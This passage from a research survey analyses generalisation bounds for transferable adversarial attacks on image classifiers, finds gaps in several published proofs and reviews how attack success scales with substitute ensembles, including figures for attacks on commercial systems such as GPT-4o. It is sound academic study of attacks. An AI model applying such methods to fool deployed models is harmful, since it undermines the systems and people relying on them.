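The same constants limit how much the attack can raise the substitute's own loss. The increase is at most $L_w\times L_w/\lambda$, which is at most $(1-\tau)L_w/P_w$ and therefore less than 1, since $L_w$ is one of the terms in $P_w$. In the example, it is at most 0.57. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, scaled down to satisfy the theorem's slope condition, an increase of 1 means that the model's probability for the right label falls to about a quarter of what it was. Such attacks can flip some labels, mainly on inputs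 where the model was not very confident.

### The assumptions and the theorem

The loss must lie between $-c$ and $c$, change by at most 1 when the network's output moves by 1, and have a gradient that obeys the same limit. This excludes the loss used to compute a transfer rate, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted label becomes wrong. The theorem therefore applies to average smooth losses and does not translate directly into percentages of fooled images.

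Every activation function must be zero at zero. The substitute's activations must also have bounded slope and curvature. Tanh and ELU, a smoothed rectifier, meet this condition, but ReLU, the most common activation, does not because it has a kink. For networks in the target class, the only further requirement on each activation is a bound $\xi_i$ on its slope, so targets may use ReLU. No matrix in either network has a dimension above $D$.

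The remaining ingredient measures how a matrix spreads its weight. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows. Its ratio to the spectral norm is at least 1, and it stays the same when somebody multiplies the whole matrix by a constant. Combine the ratios across layers into

$$Q_w=\bigg(\sum_{i=0}^{L}\frac{\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\|W_i\|_2^{2/3}}\bigg)^{3/2}.$$

The substitute's capacity term is then $R_w=P_wQ_w$. For a target with weights $v$, define $L_v$ and $Q_v$ in the same way from its matrices $V_i$ and slopes $\xi_i$. The capacity of the target class is the largest product of the two:

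$$R_V=\sup_{v}\ L_vQ_v.$$

Finally, let $X$ be the matrix with one of the $n$ inputs in each row, and let $B$ be an upper limit on its norm. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\omega$ over the draw of the sample, every substitute in the class satisfies

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gen}}(\delta^*_w)\ \le\ O\bigg(c\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\omega)}{n}}+\frac{\big(B+\frac{L_w}{\lambda}\big)\big(R_V+\frac{1}{\tau^2}L_wR_w\big)\log n\,\log D}{n}\bigg).$$

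The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits a constant factor. The square-root term is the ordinary chance variation of an average. The other term accounts for the sample's influence on the substitute and the minimising target.

### The proof

The proof has to show that a modest change in the weights changes the attacked losses only modestly. Wang and Farnia begin with the gradient. If somebody adds a matrix $\Delta_k$ to $W_k$, Lemma 3 limits the change in the network's input gradient to

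$$\frac{L_w}{\|W_k\|_2}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{L}\prod_{j=0}^{i}\gamma_j\|W_j\|_2\Big)\|\Delta_k\|_2.$$

Call this quantity $g$, and let $\tilde w$ be the altered weights. Lemma 4 turns the change in gradient into a change in attack. Both perturbations equal a gradient divided by $\lambda$, and those gradients differ for two reasons: the weights have changed, and so has the point at which the attacker evaluates them. The change of weights contributes at most $g/\lambda$. The change of point contributes at most $(1-\tau)$ times the distance between the two perturbations, by smoothness. Hence

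$$\|\delta^*_w-\delta^*_{\tilde w}\|\ \le\ (1-\tau)\,\|\delta^*_w-\delta^*_{\tilde w}\|+\frac{g}{\lambda},$$

and moving the first term on the right across gives $\|\delta^*_w-\delta^*_{\tilde w}\|\le g/(\tau\lambda)$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the peak of the attacker's objective is nearly flat and a small change in the weights can move it a long way.

The next step counts how many essentially different outcomes the weights can produce. Each choice of substitute and target yields a list of $n$ losses on the attacked sample. A cover at resolution $\epsilon$ is a finite set of such lists with the property that every possible list lies within distance $\epsilon$ of one of them, and the covering number $N(\epsilon)$ is the size of the smallest cover. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, construct covers for ordinary classifiers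 layer by layer. They approximate the first weight matrix, feed the approximate outputs into the second layer, approximate that matrix, and so on, while keeping track of how later layers magnify earlier errors. Wang and Farnia extend the chain. They reserve half of the permitted error for the target's layers and half for the substitute's, whose errors reach the losses through the perturbation. They arrive at

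$$\log N(\epsilon)\le \frac{C}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\sqrt C$ is, up to logarithms, at most the sum of a target term $(B+L_w/\lambda)R_V$ and a substitute term $L_wR_w/\lambda$.

Dudley's entropy integral converts covering numbers into Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a set of functions can match random signs. It approximates each function through a series of ever finer covers and adds up the cost at every scale:

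$$\mathfrak{R}_n\ \le\ \inf_{\alpha>0}\bigg(\frac{4\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12}{n}\int_\alpha^{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\log N(\epsilon)}\,d\epsilon\bigg).$$

With $\log N(\epsilon)=C/\epsilon^2$, the integral is $\sqrt C\log(\sqrt n/\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha=1/n$ gives $4/n^{3/2}+18\sqrt C\log(n)/n$, the source of the theorem's $\log n$ factor. The standard Rademacher theorem then bounds the difference between the sample average and the expectation for all substitutes and targets at once.

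The last step leads from this uniform bound to the difference between two minima. As before, $\hat R(v)$ is target $v$'s average loss on the attacked sample and $R(v)$ its expected loss. If $v^*$ is the target with the lowest expected loss, then

$$\min_v\hat R(v)-\min_vR(v)\ \le\ \hat R(v^*)-R(v^*)\ \le\ \max_v\big[\hat R(v)-R(v)\big].$$

The uniform bound covers the right-hand side.

### Checking the proof

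The objections that follow come from comparing the proof with the lemmas it cites, and Wang and Farnia do not discuss them.

Although the theorem divides by $n$, its bound on the gap shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, because $B$ limits the norm of the whole data matrix and so grows with the sample. If a typical input has norm $r$, then $B$ is about $r\sqrt n$, and $B/n$ is about $r/\sqrt n$. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the bound of Bartlett and colleagues more transparently, with $B$ limiting the norm of a single input and $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. Wang and Farnia define $\|\cdot\|_2$ for matrices as the spectral norm, but the covering lemma they borrow requires the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so $B$ should be read as a limit on that norm instead.

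The proof has a similar problem with the perturbations. They form a matrix with $n$ rows, but the proof limits its norm to $L_w/\lambda$, which is the limit for one row. If every row can have norm $L_w/\lambda$, the matrix norm can reach $\sqrt n\,L_w/\lambda$, so the factor $B+L_w/\lambda$ should be $B+\sqrt n\,L_w/\lambda$. This correction hardly matters when perturbations are small relative to inputs, since $B$ already grows like $\sqrt n$. With 25,000 inputs of norm 49, roughly the mean norm implied by Farnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 budget, $B$ is about 7,700 and the corrected perturbation term in the three-matrix example is about 11.

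A more serious gap concerns the covering lemma. Lemma 3.2 of Bartlett and colleagues counts the products $XA$ that a fixed data matrix $X$ can form with weight matrices $A$ of limited size. In its proof, $XA$ is a weighted average of a finite list of simple matrices, and the plain average of a few items from the list comes close to it. This works because $XA$ is linear in $A$. Wang and Farnia apply the same formula to the set of attacks $\delta^*_w(X,Y)$ that arises as one weight matrix varies. But an attack is the solution of a nonlinear equation in the weights, and averaging two weight matrices does not average their attacks, so the lemma does not give the count that their proof needs.

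One can instead cover the weight matrices directly and use Lemma 4 to translate the error in the weights into an error in the attack. Bartlett and colleagues warn that the older way of covering parameters introduces a factor of the number of parameters. Their own lemma gives a better bound if one replaces the data matrix with the identity matrix. The logarithm of the covering number then gains a factor of $D$, and the final bound gains a factor of $\sqrt D$. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, $\sqrt D$ is at least 55.

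Lemma 3 also needs repair. For a substitute with a single matrix, $h_w(x)=W_0x$, the gradient changes by exactly $\|\Delta_0\|_2$, but the lemma bounds the change by $\|W_0\|_2\|\Delta_0\|_2$, which is too small whenever $\|W_0\|_2<1$. The corresponding lemma in Farnia and colleagues has an extra term that covers this case. It also includes the norm of the input, which Lemma 3 omits. The norm is needed because a change in $W_0$ shifts the values that enter the activations by an amount proportional to the norm of the input, which changes the activations' slopes.

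The last lines of the proof drop some factors and add others. The substitute's term should contain the target's $L_v$, because a target magnifies any change in the perturbation by up to that factor, but $L_v$ is missing. Lemma 4 gives $1/\tau$ where the theorem has $1/\tau^2$, which only makes the bound looser. The final step also replaces division by $\lambda$ with multiplication by $B+L_w/\lambda$, which usually makes the bound much looser. These changes partly offset each other. In the three-matrix example, with $\tau=1/2$, $D=3{,}072$ and targets built like the substitute, a rough estimate of the repaired term is about as large as the printed one. The formula may well have the right order of magnitude for such networks, although the printed argument does not establish it.

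Wang and Farnia's proof also omits a routine step. It fixes limits on the norms before the sample is drawn, while the theorem uses the norms of the trained substitute. Bartlett and colleagues bridge the same gap by applying their bound to a grid of possible limits and allowing a small extra probability of failure for each. The same step would add only logarithmic terms to Wang and Farnia's bound.

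The bound is still not numerically useful. In the best case for the three-matrix example, every norm ratio is at its minimum of 1. If the strongest targets are built the same way, $R_V$ is about 42 and $L_wR_w$ is about 582. With $\tau=1/2$, 25,000 inputs of norm 49 and $D=3{,}072$, the capacity part of the bound is then about 60,000 before the hidden constant is included, while the error can never exceed $2c$. Reducing the capacity part to 1 would take around $10^{15}$ images.

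### A bound in one direction

Theorem 1 limits how much weaker an attack can be on new inputs than on the sample, but not how much stronger. An attacker concerned that the attack will be weaker on new inputs needs only this bound. A defender who has measured an attack on a sample and wants assurance that it won't do worse damage elsewhere needs a bound in the other direction. The same tools would give that bound, with the roles of the sample average and the expectation swapped.

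The direction Wang and Farnia chose is much easier when the attack is fixed before anyone draws the sample. The chain of inequalities at the end of the proof passes through a single target $v^*$, the one with the lowest expected loss. For a fixed attack, $v^*$ does not depend on the sample either. So the error is at most the deviation of one ordinary average from its expectation, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

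$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gen}}(\delta)\ \le\ c\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\omega)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\omega$. This holds for any attack and any target class, with no smoothness and no capacity term. For $c=1$, $\omega=0.05$ and $n=25{,}000$ the limit is 0.015.

An attacker needs the more complex bound only when evaluating the attack on data used to build it, such as the images used to train the substitute. An attacker who tests a finished attack on fresh images can use the simpler bound.

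This shortcut does not work in the opposite direction, because the target that best resists the attack on the sample depends on that sample, even when the attack does not. The capacity of the target class therefore matters again.

### Spectral regularisation and the strength of the attack

Wang and Farnia read their theorem as an argument for spectral regularisation, which keeps the spectral norms of the substitute's weight matrices small during training. Their version rescales any matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen cap $\beta$ so that its norm equals $\beta$. In the three-matrix example, lowering every factor from 2 to 1 reduces $L_w$ from 8 to 1 and $P_w$ from 14 to 3. If the ratios in $Q_w$ do not change, the substitute's term $L_wR_w$ falls by a factor of about 37. The reduction grows quickly with depth because $L_w$ is a product over layers. The target's term $R_V$ does not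 change, because the attacker does not control the target's training.

Whether this improves the attack depends on how the attacker sets $\lambda$. If the attacker keeps it at 224, the smallest value the original network allows with $\tau=1/2$, regularisation shrinks the limit on the perturbation from $1/28$ to $1/224$, so the gap is smaller but the attack is weaker. If the attacker lowers $\lambda$ to 6, the smallest value the regularised network allows, the limit rises to $1/6$, but much of the apparent reduction in the gap disappears. Before the loose last step of the proof, the substitute's term is $L_wR_w/\lambda$. The smoothness condition keeps $L_wP_w/\lambda$ at or below $1-\tau$, so this term is at most $(1-\tau)Q_w$, and $Q_w$ does not depend on the scale of the weights. The case for regularisation therefore rests partly on that loose last step.

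Neither choice matches the experiments, which use the same budget for regularised and unregularised substitutes. A regularised substitute may still give the attacker better directions, but the theorem does not address directions.

A low bound does not guarantee an effective attack. If all the substitute's weights shrink to zero, the network gives the same output for every input, its gradient vanishes and its $\lambda$-optimal attack changes nothing. Both $L_w$ and $L_wR_w$ also go to zero, so the bound is at its lowest. This zero perturbation cannot overfit, and its expected generalisation error is zero or negative, like that of any attack fixed in advance. Its population transferability score is the lowest expected loss that any target achieves on unaltered inputs.

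The attacker wants a high population score, which equals the empirical score minus the generalisation error. An attack with an empirical score of 0.60 and an error of 0.15 is better than one with an empirical score of 0.30 and an error of 0.02, because their population scores are 0.45 and 0.28. Regularisation therefore helps only if it reduces the error by more than it reduces the empirical score. Theorem 1 gives only an upper bound on the error and does not address the empirical score.

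### The same tools applied to classifiers

The target's capacity $R_V$ is the spectral complexity that Bartlett and colleagues defined for ordinary classifiers. Their Theorem 1.1 limits a network's error rate on new data to its margin error on the training set plus a term of order

$$\frac{\|X\|_2\,L_vQ_v}{\gamma\,n}\,\log D.$$

The margin is the amount by which the output for the right label exceeds the highest output for any other label, and the margin error counts training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ matters in practice because the product of spectral norms can keep growing during training after the gap between test and training error has levelled off. Bartlett and colleagues observed this when they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and dividing the product by the margin removed the growth. Wang and Farnia's bound does not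 divide by a margin, so longer training could increase its value without changing how well the attack generalises.

Any argument that treats all networks within given norm limits alike must depend to some extent on the product of spectral norms. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of such a class that grows in proportion to this product. They use their generalisation bound to compare datasets rather than reading it as a single number, and find, for instance, that CIFAR-10 looks harder with random labels than with the true ones.

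Farnia and colleagues bound the error of an adversarially trained classifier under attack, which is closer to the present subject. Their bounds cover FGM, PGD and the $\lambda$-optimal attack, and the bound for the $\lambda$-optimal attack contains the factor $1/(\lambda-\kappa)$, which resembles the $1/(\tau\lambda)$ in Lemma 4. But their attacker computes the perturbation on the very classifier under test, and the bounds concern how much of that classifier's robustness survives on new data. A large gap therefore hurts the defender, whereas in Wang and Farnia's theorem it hurts the attacker.

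Farnia and colleagues measured the defender's gap in their experiments. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 against Euclidean PGD attacks. Without spectral normalisation, its accuracy under attack was 99% on the training images and 50% on the test images, a gap of 49 points. With spectral normalisation, its accuracy was 92% on the training images and 62% on the test images, a gap of 30 points.

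## Bounds that treat the substitute models as the sample

Wang and Farnia's theorem treats the inputs as the random sample, but for an attacker altering one particular image, the relevant sample is the set of $N$ substitute models. Yao, Zhang, Tang and Liu bound the resulting error in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*.

### Transferability error

An attacker starts with an image $x_0$ with label $y$ and can choose any $x$ within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Training a network involves chance, for example in its starting weights, so the parameters $\theta$ of a trained network can be treated as a draw from a distribution over models. The population risk $L_P(x)$ is the altered image's expected loss over that distribution, and the empirical risk $L_E(x)$ is its average loss over the substitutes. The attacker wants both to be high.

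Let $x^*$ be the altered image with the highest population risk and $\hat x$ the one with the highest empirical risk. The transferability error is what the attacker loses by having to use $\hat x$:

$$\mathrm{TE}=L_P(x^*)-L_P(\hat x).$$

The transferability error is never negative. It compares two altered images by their population risk, just as excess risk compares two classifiers. The attack generalisation error instead compares one attack's score on a sample with its expected score. The transferability error also averages over models, whereas Wang and Farnia's score uses the most resistant one. An attack with zero transferability error can still be poor if no altered image within the budget fools many models.

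Suppose the attacker has only two candidates, one that fools 70% of all models and one that fools 50%, and that the two succeed or fail independently. With three independent substitutes, the attacker picks the worse candidate about 31% of the time, if ties are broken at random. With 30 substitutes, this falls to about 5%. Each wrong pick reduces the share of models fooled by 0.2, so the average transferability error is about 0.06 with three substitutes and 0.01 with 30.

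A real attacker searches an enormous set of candidates, so some of them may do unusually well on the substitutes by luck. Lemma 3.2 limits the damage. Since $\hat x$ has the highest empirical risk, $L_E(\hat x)-L_E(x^*)$ is at least zero, and adding it to the error gives

$$\mathrm{TE}\ \le\ \big[L_P(x^*)-L_E(x^*)\big]+\big[L_E(\hat x)-L_P(\hat x)\big]\ \le\ 2\sup_x\big|L_P(x)-L_E(x)\big|.$$

So the error is at most twice the largest difference between the two risks. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum of the empirical risk. If a practical algorithm falls short of the maximum by $\eta$, the bound grows by $\eta$.

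### Vulnerability and diversity

Theorem 4.1 splits the population risk into two parts when the loss is the squared error $(f(\theta;x)-y)^2$. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average output over all models. Expanding the square around $\bar f(x)$ leaves a cross term that averages to zero, so

$$\mathrm{TE}=L_P(x^*)-\underbrace{\big(\bar f(\hat x)-y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\, f(\theta;\hat x)}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

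This is the bias–variance decomposition of squared error. Yao and colleagues prove a similar identity for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals cross-entropy when there is a single correct label. They conclude that attackers should choose substitutes that are both strong and diverse, but acknowledge that attackers can't maximise both terms at once.

The identity gives little support for choosing diverse substitutes. Its variance is taken over the whole population of models, which the attacker doesn't change by picking a more varied ensemble. If the population changes, $L_P(x^*)$ changes too. A higher variance also doesn't mean that the attack fools more models. Suppose an image has label $1$, and half the models output $1$ while half output $-1$. Vulnerability and diversity are both 1, so the risk is 2, and the attack fools half the models. If all models instead output about $-0.41$,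 vulnerability is 2 and diversity is zero, so the risk is again 2, but the attack fools every model. When outputs must lie between $-1$ and $1$, the risk reaches its maximum of 4 only when every model outputs $-1$, and diversity is then zero.

### How closely inputs can match a sample of models

To use Lemma 3.2, one has to bound the largest difference between the two risks over all allowed inputs. Yao and colleagues adapt Rademacher complexity by tossing a coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each model instead of each data point:

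$$\mathcal{R}_N=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_x\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell\big(f(\theta_i;x),y\big)\Big].$$

This quantity is large if, for almost any split of the substitutes into two groups, some input fools one group but not the other. An attacker with that much freedom can overfit to the substitutes.

The linear case shows where the dependence on $N$ comes from. Let $f_i(x)=w_i^\top x$, with $\|w_i\|\le C$ and $\|x\|\le B$. For given coin tosses $\sigma_i$, the best input points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_iw_i$, so the complexity of the outputs is $\frac BN\,\mathbb{E}\|\sum_i\sigma_iw_i\|$. The cross terms between different models in the squared norm average to zero, so the expected norm is at most $C\sqrt N$ and the complexity is at most $BC/\sqrt N$.

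For networks with $l$ layers, Lemma 4.2 gives

$$\mathcal{R}_N\ \le\ \frac{\big(\sqrt{2l\log 2}+1\big)\,B\,T}{\sqrt N}.$$

$T$ is the product, over all layers, of the largest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) among the substitutes' weight matrices at each layer. The loss and the activation functions must have slope at most 1.

The printed proof uses a step that removes one weight matrix at a time, but this step requires all $N$ terms to share the matrix, and every substitute has its own. If each substitute's matrix could be chosen after the coin tosses, it could be matched to that substitute's coin, and the factor $1/\sqrt N$ would disappear. The result can still be proved because the substitutes are already fixed and only the input varies. With the label also fixed, everything after a substitute's first layer is a function of bounded slope, and a standard contraction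 inequality for vector-valued functions gives $\sqrt2\,BT/\sqrt N$. This is smaller than the printed bound at every depth.

### The price of dependence

The standard argument for data points would complete the proof if the substitutes were independent draws, but they rarely are, since attackers tend to train them on the same data for the same task. Yao and colleagues therefore use a method from *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures* (Esposito and Mondelli, 2023), which treats the variables as independent and then multiplies the resulting bound by a factor that accounts for their dependence.

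Let $P$ be the joint distribution of the substitutes, and let $Q$ draw each one independently from the same individual distribution. For $\alpha>1$, the Hellinger integral

$$H_\alpha(P\|Q)=\int\Big(\frac{dP}{dQ}\Big)^{\alpha}dQ$$

equals 1 when the substitutes are independent and is larger otherwise. Hölder's inequality then limits the probability of any event $A$:

$$P(A)\ \le\ Q(A)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,H_\alpha(P\|Q)^{1/\alpha}.$$

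So if a large gap between the two risks would be rare for independent substitutes, it is also rare for dependent ones unless $H_\alpha$ is large. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, Theorem 4.3 states that with probability at least $1-\omega$,

$$\mathrm{TE}\ \le\ 4\mathcal{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha(P\|Q)^{1/\alpha}}{\omega}}.$$

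This proof also needs a repair. It averages over two dependent draws of the whole ensemble and swaps individual models between them, which is valid only if the models within each draw are independent. Taking the averages under $Q$ fixes this, and those are the averages that the change from $P$ to $Q$ controls anyway. The theorem then holds as stated.

Yao and colleagues give an example of how the Hellinger term behaves when each model has $t$ possible parameter settings. Their calculation fits an ensemble in which $k$ of the $N$ models are exact copies of others and the rest are independent. In that case $H_2=t^k$, and the second term of the theorem becomes

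$$\sqrt{18\ln t\cdot\frac kN+\frac{36}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt2}{\omega}}.$$

The term goes to zero if $k$ grows more slowly than $N$, but not if a fixed share of the models are copies. Convergence can be very slow because $t$ is enormous. A network with just 1,000 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has $\ln t\approx11{,}090$, so a single copy keeps the term above 1 until $N$ reaches about 200,000. An attacker could get a much tighter bound by discarding the copy and applying the theorem to the remaining models.

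Whether substitutes count as independent also depends on the population. Networks trained on one dataset with separate random seeds are independent draws from the models that dataset can produce, but not from the wider population of models trained on other data, because they share whatever is peculiar to their dataset. This distinction can matter a great deal. In the MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the altered images transferred far better to a network trained on the substitute's half of the data than to one trained on the other half.

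The Hellinger term measures something different from the variance in Theorem 4.1, although Yao and colleagues interpret it as a second argument for diversity. Models drawn independently from a narrow population give the lowest possible Hellinger term, even if their predictions are nearly identical.

### The size of the bound

With independent substitutes, $\alpha=2$ and $\omega=0.05$, the second term is $\sqrt{170.2/N}$. The table compares it with the margin from Hoeffding's inequality for testing a finished altered image on $N$ fresh, independent models.

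| Number of models | Second term of Theorem 4.3 | Margin for a finished image on fresh models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.39 |
| 18 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 171 | just under 1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The transferability error can't exceed 1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem's bound is uninformative with fewer than 171 substitutes. The complexity term raises this threshold further. For three-layer networks with $T=8$ and inputs of norm at most 1, Lemma 4.2's bound on $4\mathcal{R}_N$ falls below 1 only at about 9,500 substitutes, or about 2,050 with the sharper constant. The margin in the last column bounds a simpler quantity, which is how far the image's average loss on fresh models may lie above its population risk. It can't be used to determine whether a better altered image exists.

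Even an upper bound this large shows that the error goes to zero as more independent substitutes are added, provided their norms stay bounded. It doesn't show that the error is large at $N=10$, and the two-candidate example suggests that it can be small. The bound also can't be used to rank two ensembles, because the ensemble with the smaller upper bound need not have the smaller error.

A second bound by Yao and colleagues replaces the complexity term with mutual information, which measures how strongly the altered image depends on the particular substitutes used to make it. For independent substitutes and large $\alpha$, the average difference between the population and empirical risks is at most about $\sqrt{I/(2N)}$, where $I$ is the mutual information. If the attacker chooses between two prepared images, $I\le\ln2$, so with ten substitutes the bound is about 0.19. Nobody has a comparable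 figure for a gradient attack on deep networks, where $I$ may be very large. If the substitutes are dependent, the bound gains a term that doesn't necessarily shrink as $N$ grows.

### Experiments with small networks

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. There was one network for each combination of six designs (three fully connected and three convolutional), three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights. The target was a ResNet-18, and the attack was MI-FGSM, an iterated gradient attack with momentum.

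As the number of attack steps increased to 20, success and loss rose, while the variance of the predictions stayed about ten times smaller than the loss. In a second experiment, success rose on all three datasets as the number of substitutes increased to 18. Vulnerability and variance also rose on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the variance sometimes fell, but this made little difference because it was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability.

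These results agree with the direction of the theorem but don't test the bound. Yao and colleagues don't estimate the Hellinger term or the transferability error, which would require the best possible altered image. At 18 substitutes the bound is above 3, so no result could violate it. The decomposition is an algebraic identity, so no result could contradict it either. The experiment is also a weak test of the effect of the number of substitutes, because the fully connected networks were added first and the convolutional ones later. ResNet-18 is convolutional, so some of the improvement may come from adding substitutes that resemble it.

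Another experiment tested the advice to use simpler substitutes by limiting the norm of each weight vector. Averaged over six network designs, accuracy under attack was 80.5% with the limit at 5, 77.9% at 1, and 92.1% at 0.1. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so tightening the limit from 5 to 1 strengthened the attack, but tightening it to 0.1 weakened it. The bound in Lemma 4.2 keeps falling as the norms shrink, even at limits that weaken the attack. On ImageNet, retraining three substitutes with a loss that also reduced their weight norms usually strengthened attacks slightly. For instance, the success rate of MI-FGSM against a ResNet-50 rose from 66.0% to 68.9%.

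### How success grows with the number of substitutes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 substitutes, chosen at random from a varied collection. They altered 100 images to make seven target models assign a chosen wrong label. The success rate grew roughly in proportion to $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of substitutes, so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points. This growth must eventually stop because the rate can't exceed 100%. For attacks that accept any wrong label, they had to cut the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 2/255 to keep the rate from reaching that limit.

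Liu and colleagues predict that the transferability error falls like $1/N$, faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ of Theorem 4.3. The loss is almost flat near a smooth optimum, so missing the best image by a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ changes the loss only by the order of that distance squared, or $1/N$. The result holds in the limit of many independent substitutes. For cross-entropy loss, they put the error at about $D/(2N)$, where $D$ is the number of input coordinates. Their colour images of 224 by 224 pixels have $D=150{,}528$, which gives an error of 1,176 at $N=64$, while the losses they measured lie roughly between 0 and 10. They caution that public pretrained models aren't independent draws and that the theorem doesn't directly explain their measurements.

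They also found that MI-FGSM, the attack in the experiments with 54 networks, benefits less from large ensembles. The substitutes' gradients increasingly point in different directions, so their average shrinks towards zero. In terms of Lemma 3.2, extra substitutes bring the two risks closer together, but the attacker gets further from the maximum of the empirical risk. This helps to explain why some researchers recommend more varied substitutes while others design attacks that reduce the disagreement between gradients. An attacker can choose varied models and then use an algorithm that handles their conflicting gradients.

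In later experiments, even the gain from each doubling of the number of substitute models shrank. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, learned universal perturbations from pools of CLIP encoders, networks that represent images and text in a common space. They measured success as the relative fall in accuracy, averaged over nine unseen encoders and eight datasets. It was 48.4% with one encoder, 69.2% with 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. The gain per doubling averaged about 5 points up to 16 encoders, then fell to 4.4 and 2.0. The larger pools also used more encoders at each step, but this probably matters less than pool size, because with the pool fixed at 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16.

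*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A plain ensemble attack's average success rate fell from 45.2% with four substitutes to 40.6% with three, but an attack that had four substitutes and used only two at a time reached 44.4%.

The number of networks can be misleading if many of them come from the same training run. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), one attack used 28 networks, made up of seven checkpoints from each of four models. With a basic iterated attack on CIFAR-10, it fooled transformer targets 56.1% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a different attack that used only the four models. Changing the algorithm while keeping the same four substitutes made a much larger difference, with a plain ensemble attack succeeding 15.3% of the time and the best attack 87.3%.

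Attacks on commercial systems show a similar pattern. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports 81.4% success with three substitutes and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. An earlier attack with three reached only 46.2%. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), success against GPT-4o was 13% or 16% with one substitute, 41% with two and 45% with the largest ensemble. These figures are rounded and come from a small supplementary comparison, so they are only suggestive evidence that success levels off after two substitutes.

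Wang and colleagues found that ensemble attacks consistently did better against convolutional networks, but results against transformers varied more. Theorem 4.3 assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the substitutes, so it gives no guarantee for a transformer target when all the substitutes are convolutional.

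## Bounds that include the difference between substitute and target

Unlike the ensemble bound by Yao and colleagues, several bounds allow the target to come from a different population than the substitutes. They add a term for the difference between the substitute and target models, but this term usually depends on models the attacker can't see.

### Disagreement within a class of models

In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, Zhao, Chu and colleagues analyse targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target outputs a particular wrong label $t$. A generator network turns each image into an attacked image $z$. Let $h$ be the substitute and $f$ the target, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of accurate classifiers that contains both. For a loss that counts errors, their Theorem 1 states that, with high probability,

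$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(z)\ne t\big)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf{1}\big[h(z_i)\ne t\big]\;+\;\sup_{f',f''\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf{1}\big[f'(z_i)\ne f''(z_i)\big]\;+\;\Omega.$$

The proof starts from the triangle inequality. If the target does not output $t$, then either the substitute does not output $t$ or the two models disagree. Hence

$$\mathbb{P}(f(z)\ne t)\ \le\ \mathbb{P}(h(z)\ne t)+\mathbb{P}(f(z)\ne h(z)).$$

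The attacker can't compute the last probability because it involves the target. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the largest disagreement between any two members of $\mathcal{F}$, which is at least as large. They then replace both expectations with sample averages, and $\Omega$ covers the resulting error.

The argument works for any loss that obeys the triangle inequality. The attack trains with cross-entropy, which does not. This is a minor problem, because a low cross-entropy for label $t$ means that the model's output probabilities are close to a prediction that gives $t$ probability 1, and the distance between two sets of probabilities obeys the inequality.

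### Whether the sampling term is minor

Zhao and colleagues call $\Omega$ a minor term that an attacker can usually neglect during optimisation. It has to cover both the sampling gap for the substitute's failure rate and the sampling gap for the largest disagreement.

If the generator and the substitute are fixed before the images are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality keeps both gaps small regardless of the size of $\mathcal{F}$, as it does for the generalisation error of a fixed attack. With the 49,950 training images that Zhao and colleagues used and a 5% chance that the bound fails, $\Omega$ can be as low as 0.012.

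But Zhao and colleagues train the generator on those same images. This training directly lowers both sample averages, so they may be lower than the corresponding expectations. The images also come from the ImageNet training set, and the substitutes start from classifiers already trained on that set. A valid $\Omega$ must hold for every generator and substitute that training could have produced.

Counting the possible generators gives a crude bound. A generator with $p$ parameters stored at 16 bits has $2^{16p}$ possible settings, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives a margin of about $\sqrt{11.1\,p/(2n)}$ for each gap. With 49,950 images, this margin exceeds 1 once the generator has about 9,000 parameters, and image generators often have millions. A better argument might give a much smaller margin. The true gap may also be small, as it was for the universal perturbations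 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Still, calling $\Omega$ minor requires evidence about the generator, which the theorem doesn't provide.

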